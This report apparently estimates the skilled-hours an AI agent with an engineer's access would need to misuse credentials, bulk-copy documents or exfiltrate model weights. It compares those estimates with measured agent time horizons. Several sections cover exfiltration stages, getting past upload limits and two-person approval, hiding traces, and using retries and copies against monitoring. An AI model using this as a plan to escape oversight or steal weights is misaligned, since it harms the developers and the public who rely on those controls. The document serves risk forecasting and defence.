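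Missing logs hide the beginnings of long intrusions. Mandiant reports that cases involving one stealthy piece of malware lasted an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and sometimes for only 24 hours. It also excluded cases that its investigators could not clarify sufficiently, which probably removes some of the intruders who were best at hiding their activity.

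Failed attempts are missing too, at least from the times to data theft. As with the timed hacking tasks, leaving them out makes protected data look easier to steal than it is.

Some of the missing cases are short and easy, though. An employee who opens a file out of curiosity, using an account that already has access, may need only a minute and leave a log entry that looks like ordinary work. Incident reports probably miss most such misuse, so an owner can't use them to estimate how often an agent with broad permissions could do the same.

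Test attacks avoid part of this problem because the testers know what they did even if the defenders never notice. If real intruders had carried out the federal agency test, there would have been no incident to report after five months. But CISA found insufficient controls at both the agency and the infrastructure organisation, and tests that reveal serious failures are probably the most likely to be published as lessons for others. For a company that guards its model weights well, 40 to 240 hours is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

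## An estimate built stage by stage

None of the test attacks described above targeted model weights, so the best guide to weight theft is expert judgement. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, budget and existing access, then worked out what security a company would need against each class. It did not estimate how many hours a theft would take.

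### RAND's attacker classes in person-hours

Each class has an upper limit. An amateur operation, for example, is no more capable than one person with some professional experience working for several days on a budget of up to $1,000. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged two years later.

RAND does not say how many days or months "several" means. The person-hours in the table assume three to six, with eight-hour days, 40-hour weeks and 160-hour months.

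| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Person-hours |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Amateur | 1 | several days | $1,000 | 24–48 |
| Individual professional | 1 | several weeks | $10,000 | 120–240 |
| Criminal syndicate | 10 | several months | $1 million | 4,800–9,600 |

The two highest classes, mostly state operations, start at 100 people working for a year, or roughly 200,000 hours.

These are the hours an attacker has, and a theft might take fewer. RAND pairs each class with a security level from 1 to 5. A company at level 2 should stop most individual professionals but can't count on stopping a syndicate. Stealing its weights from outside should therefore usually take more work than one competent person can do in 120 to 240 hours, while ten professionals working for months might well succeed. The classes don't show where between 240 and 9,600 hours the theft becomes likely.

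Inside access can replace much of this labour. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because the two cost about as much to defend against, although an insider has far less money and expertise. This doesn't make access equivalent to exactly 4,800 hours of work, because an employee who can read the weights directly may need only an afternoon to copy them, while one who can't may never manage it.

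Honesty is the main thing that stops people with direct access from leaking the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo imagines a company that gives 50 employees full access and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights would be about 37%.

An agent with an engineer's permissions usually has fewer options than such an employee. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, and several, such as breaking into a building, require physical presence. An agent working alone at a command line has to get the weights out over the network.

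### A forecast based on a poll

The other main published estimate is about an AI copying itself. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, used a poll of about ten people at an online security workshop. The poll asked how long a hacking task an AI would need to be able to do before it could copy itself out of a data centre despite human protections. In the scenario, the AI was doing automated research in a data centre secured to RAND's level 4, which should stop most standard operations by state-backed groups.

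The combined estimate was 303 days, which Dean treats as roughly 3,000 hours. That estimate is for a top team of five, so it could represent as many as 15,000 person-hours. A time horizon measures sequential work, so the 3,000-hour figure is the closer match.

Even so, the 3,000 hours is an estimate of the general level of skill an AI would need, not of how long the theft would take. Someone might think that only an AI capable of year-long projects could dependably complete a three-month one. The scenario also assumes much stronger security than most AI companies have had.

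With so few answers, a single one can also change the estimate a lot. If the 303 days is an ordinary average, nine answers of 60 days and one of 2,500 would produce almost the same figure. Security experts tend to disagree about such quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine experts how AI would change one type of attack. Their answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attempts per year, than on probabilities.

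### Hours for each stage

Neither estimate divides the work into stages, so neither shows which parts an agent could skip. The table below lists the stages, but its hours are illustrative figures made for this report, not published estimates. They cover active work by a skilled person who is new to the system and starts with an ordinary engineer's account.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Support |
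|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Learning the environment | 4 | 12 | 40 | Moderate |
| Gaining wider rights | 2 | 10 | 60 | Best |
| Finding and preparing the data | 1 | 4 | 16 | Weak |
| Moving it | 1 | 6 | 40 | Weak |
| Avoiding or removing traces | 2 | 10 | 80 | Weakest |
| **Total** | **10** | **42** | **236** | |

The low value for learning the environment is four hours, close to the 3.4 hours that intruders in the Sophos cases took to target the system that manages accounts. The high value is one working week, about the time CISA's testers took to reach several servers at the infrastructure organisation. An agent may need much less time if it has already explored the system for a legitimate task and kept notes. RAND similarly notes that states reuse tools and access from earlier operations, so another attack costs them less than developing one from scratch.

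The estimate for gaining wider rights has the best support because this stage most resembles the tasks that researchers have timed. AISI's longest self-contained hacking tasks take an expert eight to 12 hours, so ten hours is reasonable for getting past one difficult obstacle. The middle values for learning the environment and gaining wider rights add up to 22 hours, close to the 14 or 20 hours for AISI's simulated network. The high values add up to 100 hours, within the 40 to 240 hours calculated for CISA's infrastructure test.

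Sixty hours could still be too few at a well-defended company. RAND asked its experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible it would be for each class of attacker to expand illegitimate access. Amateurs scored 2, individual professionals 3, and the class containing syndicates and insiders 5. The experts assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and even there doubted that a professional with several weeks would succeed. The score of 5 describes the most capable attackers in the class, so it may not apply to a lone insider.

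The values for finding and preparing the data are mostly guesswork. The theft that began four minutes after entry is a poor guide, because finding a particular file takes longer unless the agent already uses that file for its daily work.

The evidence on moving data is no better, because investigators can see when the data left but not how long anyone worked on the transfer. One hour would be enough for an ordinary copy on a network that allows one, while forty hours would give someone time to study the limits on outgoing traffic and return many times to a slow transfer.

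The estimate for avoiding or removing traces has the weakest support of any stage. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and CISA's team deliberately left the logs intact. METR's 2026 study of whether AI systems could run unauthorised copies inside AI companies provides a rough check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being an evil Claude and working out how to get away with it. At 40 hours a week, that is 120 hours, which equals the combined high values for learning the environment and avoiding traces. The exact match is a coincidence, and the tester's goal was not theft, but the high values are at least plausible for a company that monitors its own systems.

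Finding the data, moving it and hiding the traces make up 20 of the 42 hours in the middle column and 136 of the 236 in the high column, so the longest estimates are also the least certain.

### Why the totals need care

The full range of 10 to 236 hours runs from every stage going well to every stage going badly. Suppose each stage has a one-in-ten chance of taking its low value, a one-in-ten chance of taking its high value, and otherwise takes its middle value. If the five stages are independent, each extreme has a one-in-100,000 chance of occurring, and about 85% of the totals fall between 34 and 107 hours.

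The average total under these assumptions is 58 hours rather than 42, because a stage that goes badly adds far more time than a stage that goes well saves. Murray and colleagues combined their experts' estimates in a similar way, using a computer to draw random values many times and recording the range of results.

However, the stages are not independent. A company that restricts its engineers' permissions probably also monitors its network and limits outgoing traffic, so most of its values will be high, while a careless company's values will tend to be low. The totals of 10 and 236 hours are therefore more useful as descriptions of two different companies than as limits for one.

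Failed attempts add hours too. If each approach takes ten hours and has a one-in-five chance of working, a person will need five approaches on average, or 50 hours. Dean makes a similar assumption when comparing hacking competitions with attacks on real systems, where a team might have to try about five equally long approaches before one works.

Applying that allowance to the stage of gaining wider rights raises the middle value from ten hours to 50, close to the high value of 60. Multiplying the whole chain by five would be a mistake, because someone who fails to gain wider rights doesn't have to learn the environment again from the beginning. Some failures also alert the owner and end the attempt.

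Secrecy adds more time than the hours estimated for avoiding traces. It also slows the other stages, because a person who has to stay unnoticed can't try every idea as it comes up. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, controlled every intrusion by hand, which takes far more labour than letting software spread automatically. If secrecy doubled the middle values for the other four stages, the total would rise from 42 hours to 74.

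### Transfer time

Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave the network. Dean assumed that a leading model's weights would take up eight terabytes by December 2026. The table compares a file of that size with 200 gigabytes of ordinary company documents.

| Permitted rate | 200 gigabytes | 8 terabytes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | 18 hours |
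| 100 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 7.4 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 200 days | 22 years |

Almost all of this time is spent waiting. Someone who spends ten minutes a day checking on a 74-day transfer does about 12 hours of work. An agent's time horizon has little bearing on whether it can wait.

A longer transfer gives the owner more time to notice it. If the owner has a 2% chance of detecting the transfer each day, the chance of catching it is about 14% over 7.4 days and about 78% over 74 days. A strict limit on outgoing data can therefore stop a theft that an agent has the skill to carry out.

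Very low limits could make the theft pointless. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) assumes GPT-4 is two terabytes, so copying it at one gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days, although compression could shorten that. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that extremely slow leaks may not matter economically, since the model could be out of date before the copy is complete.

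A company that serves a popular model has to send out a lot of data, which makes it hard to set a low upload limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this may be less of a problem than it seems, because the text a company's best model produces over its lifetime might not be much larger than the model's weights, and compression could reduce it further. The author, who does not claim to be a security expert, gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing any theft that doesn't involve getting past the data centre's physical security. The author put the chance that a serious effort to restrict uploads would at least be a useful line of defence at 60%.

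Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

### Misusing a credential

The easiest case is an agent that briefly uses a credential for something the credential was not meant for. Suppose the agent has a password for a test database and finds that the same password opens a database of customer records. It reads a few records and stops. It does not need wider access rights, and it has almost no data to move.

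That leaves learning the environment, finding the data and avoiding traces, which total seven hours at their low values. If the agent came across both databases during its normal work and makes no effort to hide, a skilled person in the same position might need only a few minutes.

RAND's scores for attackers who exploit exposed credentials also suggest that skill makes little difference. Amateurs and individual professionals both scored 3, and syndicates scored 4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the theft of technical ideas rather than weights. They found that experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, mainly because the method relies on the defender's mistakes.

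### Copying in bulk from an ordinary company

In a harder case, an agent at an ordinary company copies 200 gigabytes of confidential documents that its account is not supposed to open. The middle column, the natural starting point, gives an estimate of 42 hours of skilled human work.

If the agent's account can already open the documents, the ten hours for gaining wider rights are not needed and the total falls to 32 hours. If the company also barely monitors its logs and outgoing traffic, the estimates for moving the data and avoiding traces fall to their low values, and the total falls to 19 hours. Several strong controls could raise the total above 100 hours. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer itself would take 4.4 hours.

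An agent that wanted valuable information might not need to copy data in bulk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the ideas behind an AI model can leak through a conversation or a short written description. Stealing such an idea would take almost no transfer time, and a limit on outgoing data would do little to stop it.

### Stealing weights that need two people's approval

The hardest case is a laboratory where two people must approve any access to the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced this rule and early limits on the rate of outgoing data, as part of more than 100 security controls. RAND's level 3 includes approval by more than one person and software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them freely.

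In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, while some were well behind.

The high column gives 236 hours for this case, but more work may not be enough to get past two-person approval. An agent acting under one engineer's name can't supply the second approval. The theft would depend on a mistake by the laboratory, such as a colleague who approves a request without checking it or a copy of the weights that the rule does not cover. Without such a mistake, the theft may be impossible for the agent, and the estimate in hours would not apply.

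The transfer is a separate obstacle. To copy eight terabytes in two months, the agent would have to average about 12 megabits per second. Dean uses two months as the test of whether a company's weights are secure, but also gives a rate of 2.5 terabytes a month for a file of this size. At that rate, the copying would take more than three months. Anthropic hopes eventually to set its transfer limits so low that an intruder would struggle to copy the weights before being detected, even after taking over much of its system.

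The published estimates are much higher than 236 hours. RAND's syndicate has 4,800 to 9,600 person-hours, and Dean's poll suggests that an AI would need to be able to do tasks of about 3,000 hours. Both figures are probably too high for an agent that starts inside a laboratory at level 3, since the syndicate has to break in from outside and the poll assumed level 4. But 236 hours is probably too low, because the values for moving the data and hiding the traces rest on very little evidence and the total allows for few failed attempts. Where a route exists, several hundred hours is a reasonable estimate, and a few thousand is possible.

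## Agents' measured time horizons set against the estimated hours

An agent's 50% horizon gives its chance of success at only one task length. Estimates for a misuse chain range from 10 to 236 hours, so finding an agent's chance of completing one requires the full curve of success rate against task length.

### From a horizon to a probability

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

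In this formula, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the steepness, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any b. The curve is logistic and fitted to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from 100 hours to 200.

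Those odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal (h/t)^b. Doubling the length of a task halves the odds if b is 1 and cuts them by a third if b is 0.585.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the matching formula for the horizon at any success rate p, which is h50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/b), where h50 is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon, h80, is h50 × (1/4)^(1/b). Rearranging gives the steepness from the two horizons, b = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80).

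The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original time horizons for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 10.7, so b is 1.386/2.371, or 0.585. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, seems to have a steeper curve. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that it could complete tasks of roughly 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If 16 hours is the 50% horizon, the ratio is 4 and b is 1.

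The steeper curve is probably the better guide to long tasks. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty term. Penalties in this kind of regression usually pull the slope towards zero, so the slope of 0.585 for Opus 4.5 is probably too low.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust it. Fithian re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. A single curve fitted to all the tasks will therefore tend to be too flat for those that take many hours. The 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 falls within the range where difficulty hardly rises.

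### Horizons on software tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

The table shows how agents' measured time horizons have grown. The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision that enlarged the task set. The row for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, a METR researcher.

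| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3–66 |

METR used different tasks to measure Mythos Preview's 16 hours in the spring and the 27 hours in November, so the seemingly slow increase isn't a growth rate that can be compared with these.

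Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says the same November results show that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, because an agent with that horizon should complete about 40% of 40-hour tasks if b is 1.

For a horizon of 27 hours, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours if b is 1, and 2.5 hours if b is 0.585. The higher figure has indirect support from a rule of thumb Naam describes, which predicts a model's 80% horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. The multiples in Naam's article imply about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's.

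### Horizons on hacking tasks

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on self-contained hacking tasks, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert that long. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

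At that pace, a 16-minute time horizon would have grown to about two hours by late November 2026. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far above the trend by the spring.

AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. The cap makes old and new models comparable, but AISI says it understates what recent models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

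In Lyptus's study, the 50% time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a larger token budget. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that increase equals about eight months of progress. But the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the study's longest task.

An agent inside an AI company may have a very large budget. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of the company's models a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A time horizon measured under a tight spending cap is therefore a poor guide to what such an agent could do.

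AISI tests longer tasks on simulated networks, where it allowed up to 100 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview took over the 32-step corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same Mythos version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expects that a higher token limit would have improved the results.

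These results agree fairly well with the software horizons. If Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b is 1, it should complete a 20-hour task 44% of the time and a 14-hour task 53% of the time. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (60%), but a result from so few attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

### Chances of completing a misuse chain

The next table applies a 27-hour horizon to the estimates for different chains. The last column replaces the logistic curve with the simpler assumption that the agent runs the same risk of fatal failure in every hour of work. Under that assumption, the agent's chance of success halves with every additional 27 hours.

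| Chain | Hours | b = 1 | b = 0.585 | Constant hourly risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brief misuse of a credential | 7 | 79% | 69% | 84% |
| Every stage easy | 10 | 73% | 64% | 77% |
| Bulk copying of readable files, little monitoring | 19 | 59% | 55% | 61% |
| Bulk copying, middle estimate | 42 | 39% | 44% | 34% |
| The same, if secrecy slows every other stage | 74 | 27% | 36% | 15% |
| Weight theft, high estimate | 236 | 10% | 22% | 0.2% |

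For tasks of up to 42 hours, the choice of curve makes little difference. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would probably complete the easy chains, but would have somewhat less than an even chance of copying documents in bulk.

Estimates of an agent's chance of success on a 236-hour task range from one in 500 to more than one in five. Results on shorter tasks can't show which estimate is right, because the curves are so similar at those lengths. For example, if the risk of failure is the same every hour, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours, which is close to the 6.75 hours given by the logistic curve with b at 1.

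The last row also assumes that two-person approval has left some route to the weights open.

The chance of success also depends on the chain's length, which is uncertain. In the earlier calculation with independent stages, about 85% of the totals fell between 34 and 107 hours. With b at 1, the chance of success is 44% for a 34-hour chain and 20% for a 107-hour chain.

Dividing the chain into stages lowers the agent's estimated chance of success. The middle column's five stages take 12, 10, 4, 6 and 10 hours. With b at 1, the agent's chances of completing each stage as a separate task multiply to 26%, compared with 39% for one 42-hour task. Multiplying them assumes that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. But an agent that has mastered an unfamiliar system in the first stage will probably do better than average in the rest, so 26% is likely to be too low.

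### How soon longer chains come within reach

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will grow from 27 to 236 hours in 3.1 doublings, or about 11 months. The table's starting date is November 2026.

| Length of chain | Months to a 50% chance | Months to 80%, b = 1 | Months to 80%, b = 0.585 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 hours | already reached | 2 | 7 |
| 42 hours | 2 | 9–10 | 15 |
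| 236 hours | 11 | 18 | 24 |

Agents would reach the 3,000-hour figure from Dean's poll in about two years at the 50% level. All these dates assume that growth stays exponential, that the steepness doesn't change, that owners' defences don't improve, and that a misuse chain is as hard for an agent as a test task of the same length.

The pace is also uncertain. METR's original trend, which began in 2019, had a doubling time of about seven months. Time horizons would reach 236 hours in 22 months at that rate, or in about 15 months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks.

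Forecasts of agents' time horizons can change within months. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered such predictions much too conservative because of the Opus 4.6 result. The November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January prediction, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

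### Reliability when mistakes are visible

METR's tests mostly score the final result. An agent that runs a wrong command can read the error message and try something else, and if it finishes, it scores as well as one that made no mistakes. In covert credential abuse or weight theft, a mistake that somebody notices can end the attempt.

Suppose an agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps, as in AISI's corporate network, and each step carries a 2% risk of alerting the owner. The agent would get through all of them unnoticed about 52% of the time, or 19% of the time if the risk at each step were 5%. For an 80% chance of staying unnoticed, the risk at each step has to be below about 0.7%.

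If the agent has a 39% chance of completing the 42 hours of work and a 52% chance of staying unnoticed, and the two are independent, its chance of doing both is about 20%. The middle estimate allows ten hours for concealment, which is meant to reduce the risk of a slip but doesn't remove it.

If failure would be nine times as bad for an agent as success would be good, the agent needs a 90% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. With a 27-hour horizon, it has that chance only on tasks of up to three hours if b is 1, or 38 minutes if b is 0.585. Very few misuse chains are that short, so an agent that judged its chances accurately and feared discovery this much would attempt almost none of them, even if it had no objection to misuse.

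The formula becomes useless at still higher reliability. At 99%, it gives a horizon of 16 minutes for one steepness and 38 seconds for the other. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have followed very similar trends.

### Retries and many copies

An agent can be much less reliable and still succeed if nobody notices its failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the owner notices each failed attempt with probability d and then stops the agent, the agent eventually succeeds with probability s/(s + d(1 − s)).

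For the 42-hour chain, s is 39%, and this is the agent's chance of eventual success if the owner notices every failure, because the agent then effectively has one try. The chance rises to 56% if the owner notices half of the failures, and to 87% if the owner notices only a tenth. For the 236-hour chain, noticing a tenth of failures instead of all of them would raise the chance from 10% to 53%. When b is 1, dividing d by ten has the same effect as multiplying the agent's horizon by ten, so good monitoring can offset a good deal of growth in ability.

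These figures are upper limits because they assume that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, which is often false. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it succeeds half the time on those, always succeeds on another third, and always fails on the rest, its overall success rate is 50% with one try and only 67% with unlimited tries. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance, repeated tries would bring the rate close to 100%.

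Running many copies of an agent has similar benefits and limits. If ten copies each had an independent 10% chance of completing the 236-hour chain, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. But copies of one model tend to get stuck on the same problems, so the real chance would probably be lower. On average nine of the ten would fail, and a single alert might lead the owner to restrict them all.

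Retries help most with steps that the agent can attempt privately and with little effort, such as working out how a program behaves from a copy of its code, and least with steps that leave a record in someone else's logs. A chain contains both kinds, so how reliable the agent must be depends on how many of the difficult steps the system's owner can see.

### Test ceilings and error bars

The best models have reached the ceiling of AISI's hacking tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap.

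A perfect score on six tasks sets a lower limit on ability but no useful upper limit. If the six are a random sample of ten-hour tasks, a model that could do only 61% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of doing all six. With b at 1, a 61% success rate at ten hours implies a horizon of about 15 hours. A perfect score is also compatible with success rates of 95% and 99%, which imply horizons of 190 and 990 hours with the same b.

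METR faced the same problem when it added Mythos Preview to its public measurements in May 2026, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Lee (2026) had suggested a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With b at 1, the chance of completing a 42-hour misuse chain is 11% at the low end and 61% at the high end. If the 27-hour estimate were equally uncertain in relative terms, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to about 150 hours, and an agent's chance of completing the 236-hour chain would be between 5% and 39%.

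METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task groups, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. The intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks happen to be in the set. They don't account for errors that affect every task, such as a consistent mistake in the human times.

The human times are least certain for long tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the others. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are mostly estimates too.

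Changing the tasks can also change the measured time horizon of the same model. METR's January revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and more than halved its estimate for one version of GPT-4.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were hacking challenges or machine-learning work, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do, and the critique concludes that the results are unlikely to generalise to other work. The concentration on hacking makes the measure more relevant to misuse, though, because breaking through a system's protections uses the same skills.

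### Success rates on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for the work their own staff give to agents, a check that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

Placing each group at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives two points for each month, the minimum needed to fit METR's curve. For October, the fitted 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the slope b is 0.66. An agent with that curve would have a 27% chance of completing a 10-hour chain, a 12.5% chance at 42 hours and a 4% chance at 236 hours.

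Much of the gap between 2.2 hours and METR's 27 may come from the people used for comparison. OpenAI's hours presumably describe staff who know the company's systems, whereas METR times newcomers. Naam cites estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmer METR assumes. Multiplying the 2.2-hour horizon by ten would give 22 hours and about a 40% chance of completing a 42-hour chain, almost the same chance as METR's figures give. The estimates for a misuse chain also assume a newcomer, so some correction is appropriate, but a factor of ten is the plausible maximum.

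Some tasks in OpenAI's data were also ambiguous or impossible, or failed because of faulty tools. After adjusting for this, Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and at nine minutes in similar data from Google.

That 80% horizon has grown slowly. In the two-point fit, the 50% horizon more than doubled from about 50 minutes in March to its October level, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. These figures are extrapolated from two points, but Naam, using more of OpenAI's data, also finds slow growth at 80% between June and October. METR's first results for Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern, with a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon about the same as older models'. If this continues, agents will be able to complete long misuse chains some of the time well before they can do so reliably, and the dates above for an 80% chance will be too early.

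## Whether horizons from software tasks hold for infrastructure operations

METR measures time horizons mostly on software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. The original 2025 paper was later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to reflect this limit. A misuse chain would take place on live systems, where an agent also needs to be skilled at infrastructure operations, which means running and changing the servers, accounts, networks and cloud services that other people are using. If agents are worse at this work than at software tasks of the same length, the chances calculated from a 27-hour horizon are too high.

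### What is different about a live system

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. It runs each agent six times on each task, and the runs are independent, so any damage an agent does in one run doesn't carry over to the next. A live system doesn't reset, so if an agent locks its own account or deletes a file it needs, the remaining steps may become impossible.

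METR's researchers have themselves listed differences between their test tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Very few of the test tasks penalize mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other autonomous agents, whose cooperation or competition would probably make the work harder.

A 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview predicts its success on AISI's simulated corporate network fairly well. Witkin therefore goes too far, at least for the abilities a misuse chain needs, in concluding that it is hard to say what of substance we learn from the measure. But the network had no defenders, and each of the ten attempts presumably began with a fresh copy, so the result is little evidence that horizons predict success on live systems that people are watching.

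Tasks also take people longer when they involve actions that can't be undone. An engineer might spend two hours preparing and checking a change that takes ten minutes to make. An agent that doesn't care whether it causes an outage could skip most of the preparation, so the task would be easier for it than other two-hour tasks. An agent that wants to stay unnoticed would need to be more careful, because people investigate outages.

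Incomplete information slows an agent down. METR's instructions include what the agent needs to know about the system, but a company's documentation may be outdated or missing. Real work also depends on earlier conversations and on habits nobody has written down. For example, an engineer may know that a server labelled as a spare is the one everybody uses. An agent can partly compensate by reading quickly.

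Vague goals are less of a problem for an agent that misuses its access, because it has chosen the goal itself. Lee points out that people at work often don't know what needs doing, and that goals may change as a project goes on. The agent doesn't have to work out what a customer wants or persuade a colleague that the result is good enough.

For the same reason, the lack of an automatic check matters less for theft than for most operations work. An agent that tries a password finds out immediately whether it works, whereas an engineer who changes a busy service may not know for days whether the change made it less reliable. But the agent cannot reliably tell whether anyone has noticed it, and may learn that it was detected only when its session ends.

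That difference probably affects how quickly each ability improves. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents may therefore improve faster at gaining access and moving data than at judging whether a step will attract attention.

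Other people can notice a covert agent, and it also has to work without their help. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong can correct it, but an agent with a covert aim can't ask for that correction without revealing the aim, so only its unaided success rate is relevant.

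Harder tasks also seem to be harder to hide behind other tasks. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, summarises an October 2025 study by Cheng, Kwa and Parikh in which agents tried to solve a secondary task without a monitor noticing. Harder secondary tasks were easier to detect, although small models could learn to evade larger monitors. The study used question-answering tasks rather than operations, so its results are only suggestive for a chain of operations that takes days.

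Waiting is the one difference that clearly favours an agent. After an overnight job or a slow approval, a person may need half an hour to remember where things stood, while an agent with good notes loses very little. But the system may have changed in the meantime, and the owner may have ended the session.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR compared horizons across several domains in 2025 and found similar exponential growth in each, but from different starting levels. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Thomas Kwa wrote METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits in response to readers who had misinterpreted the horizons. A 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean an agent can do 27 hours of any skilled work.

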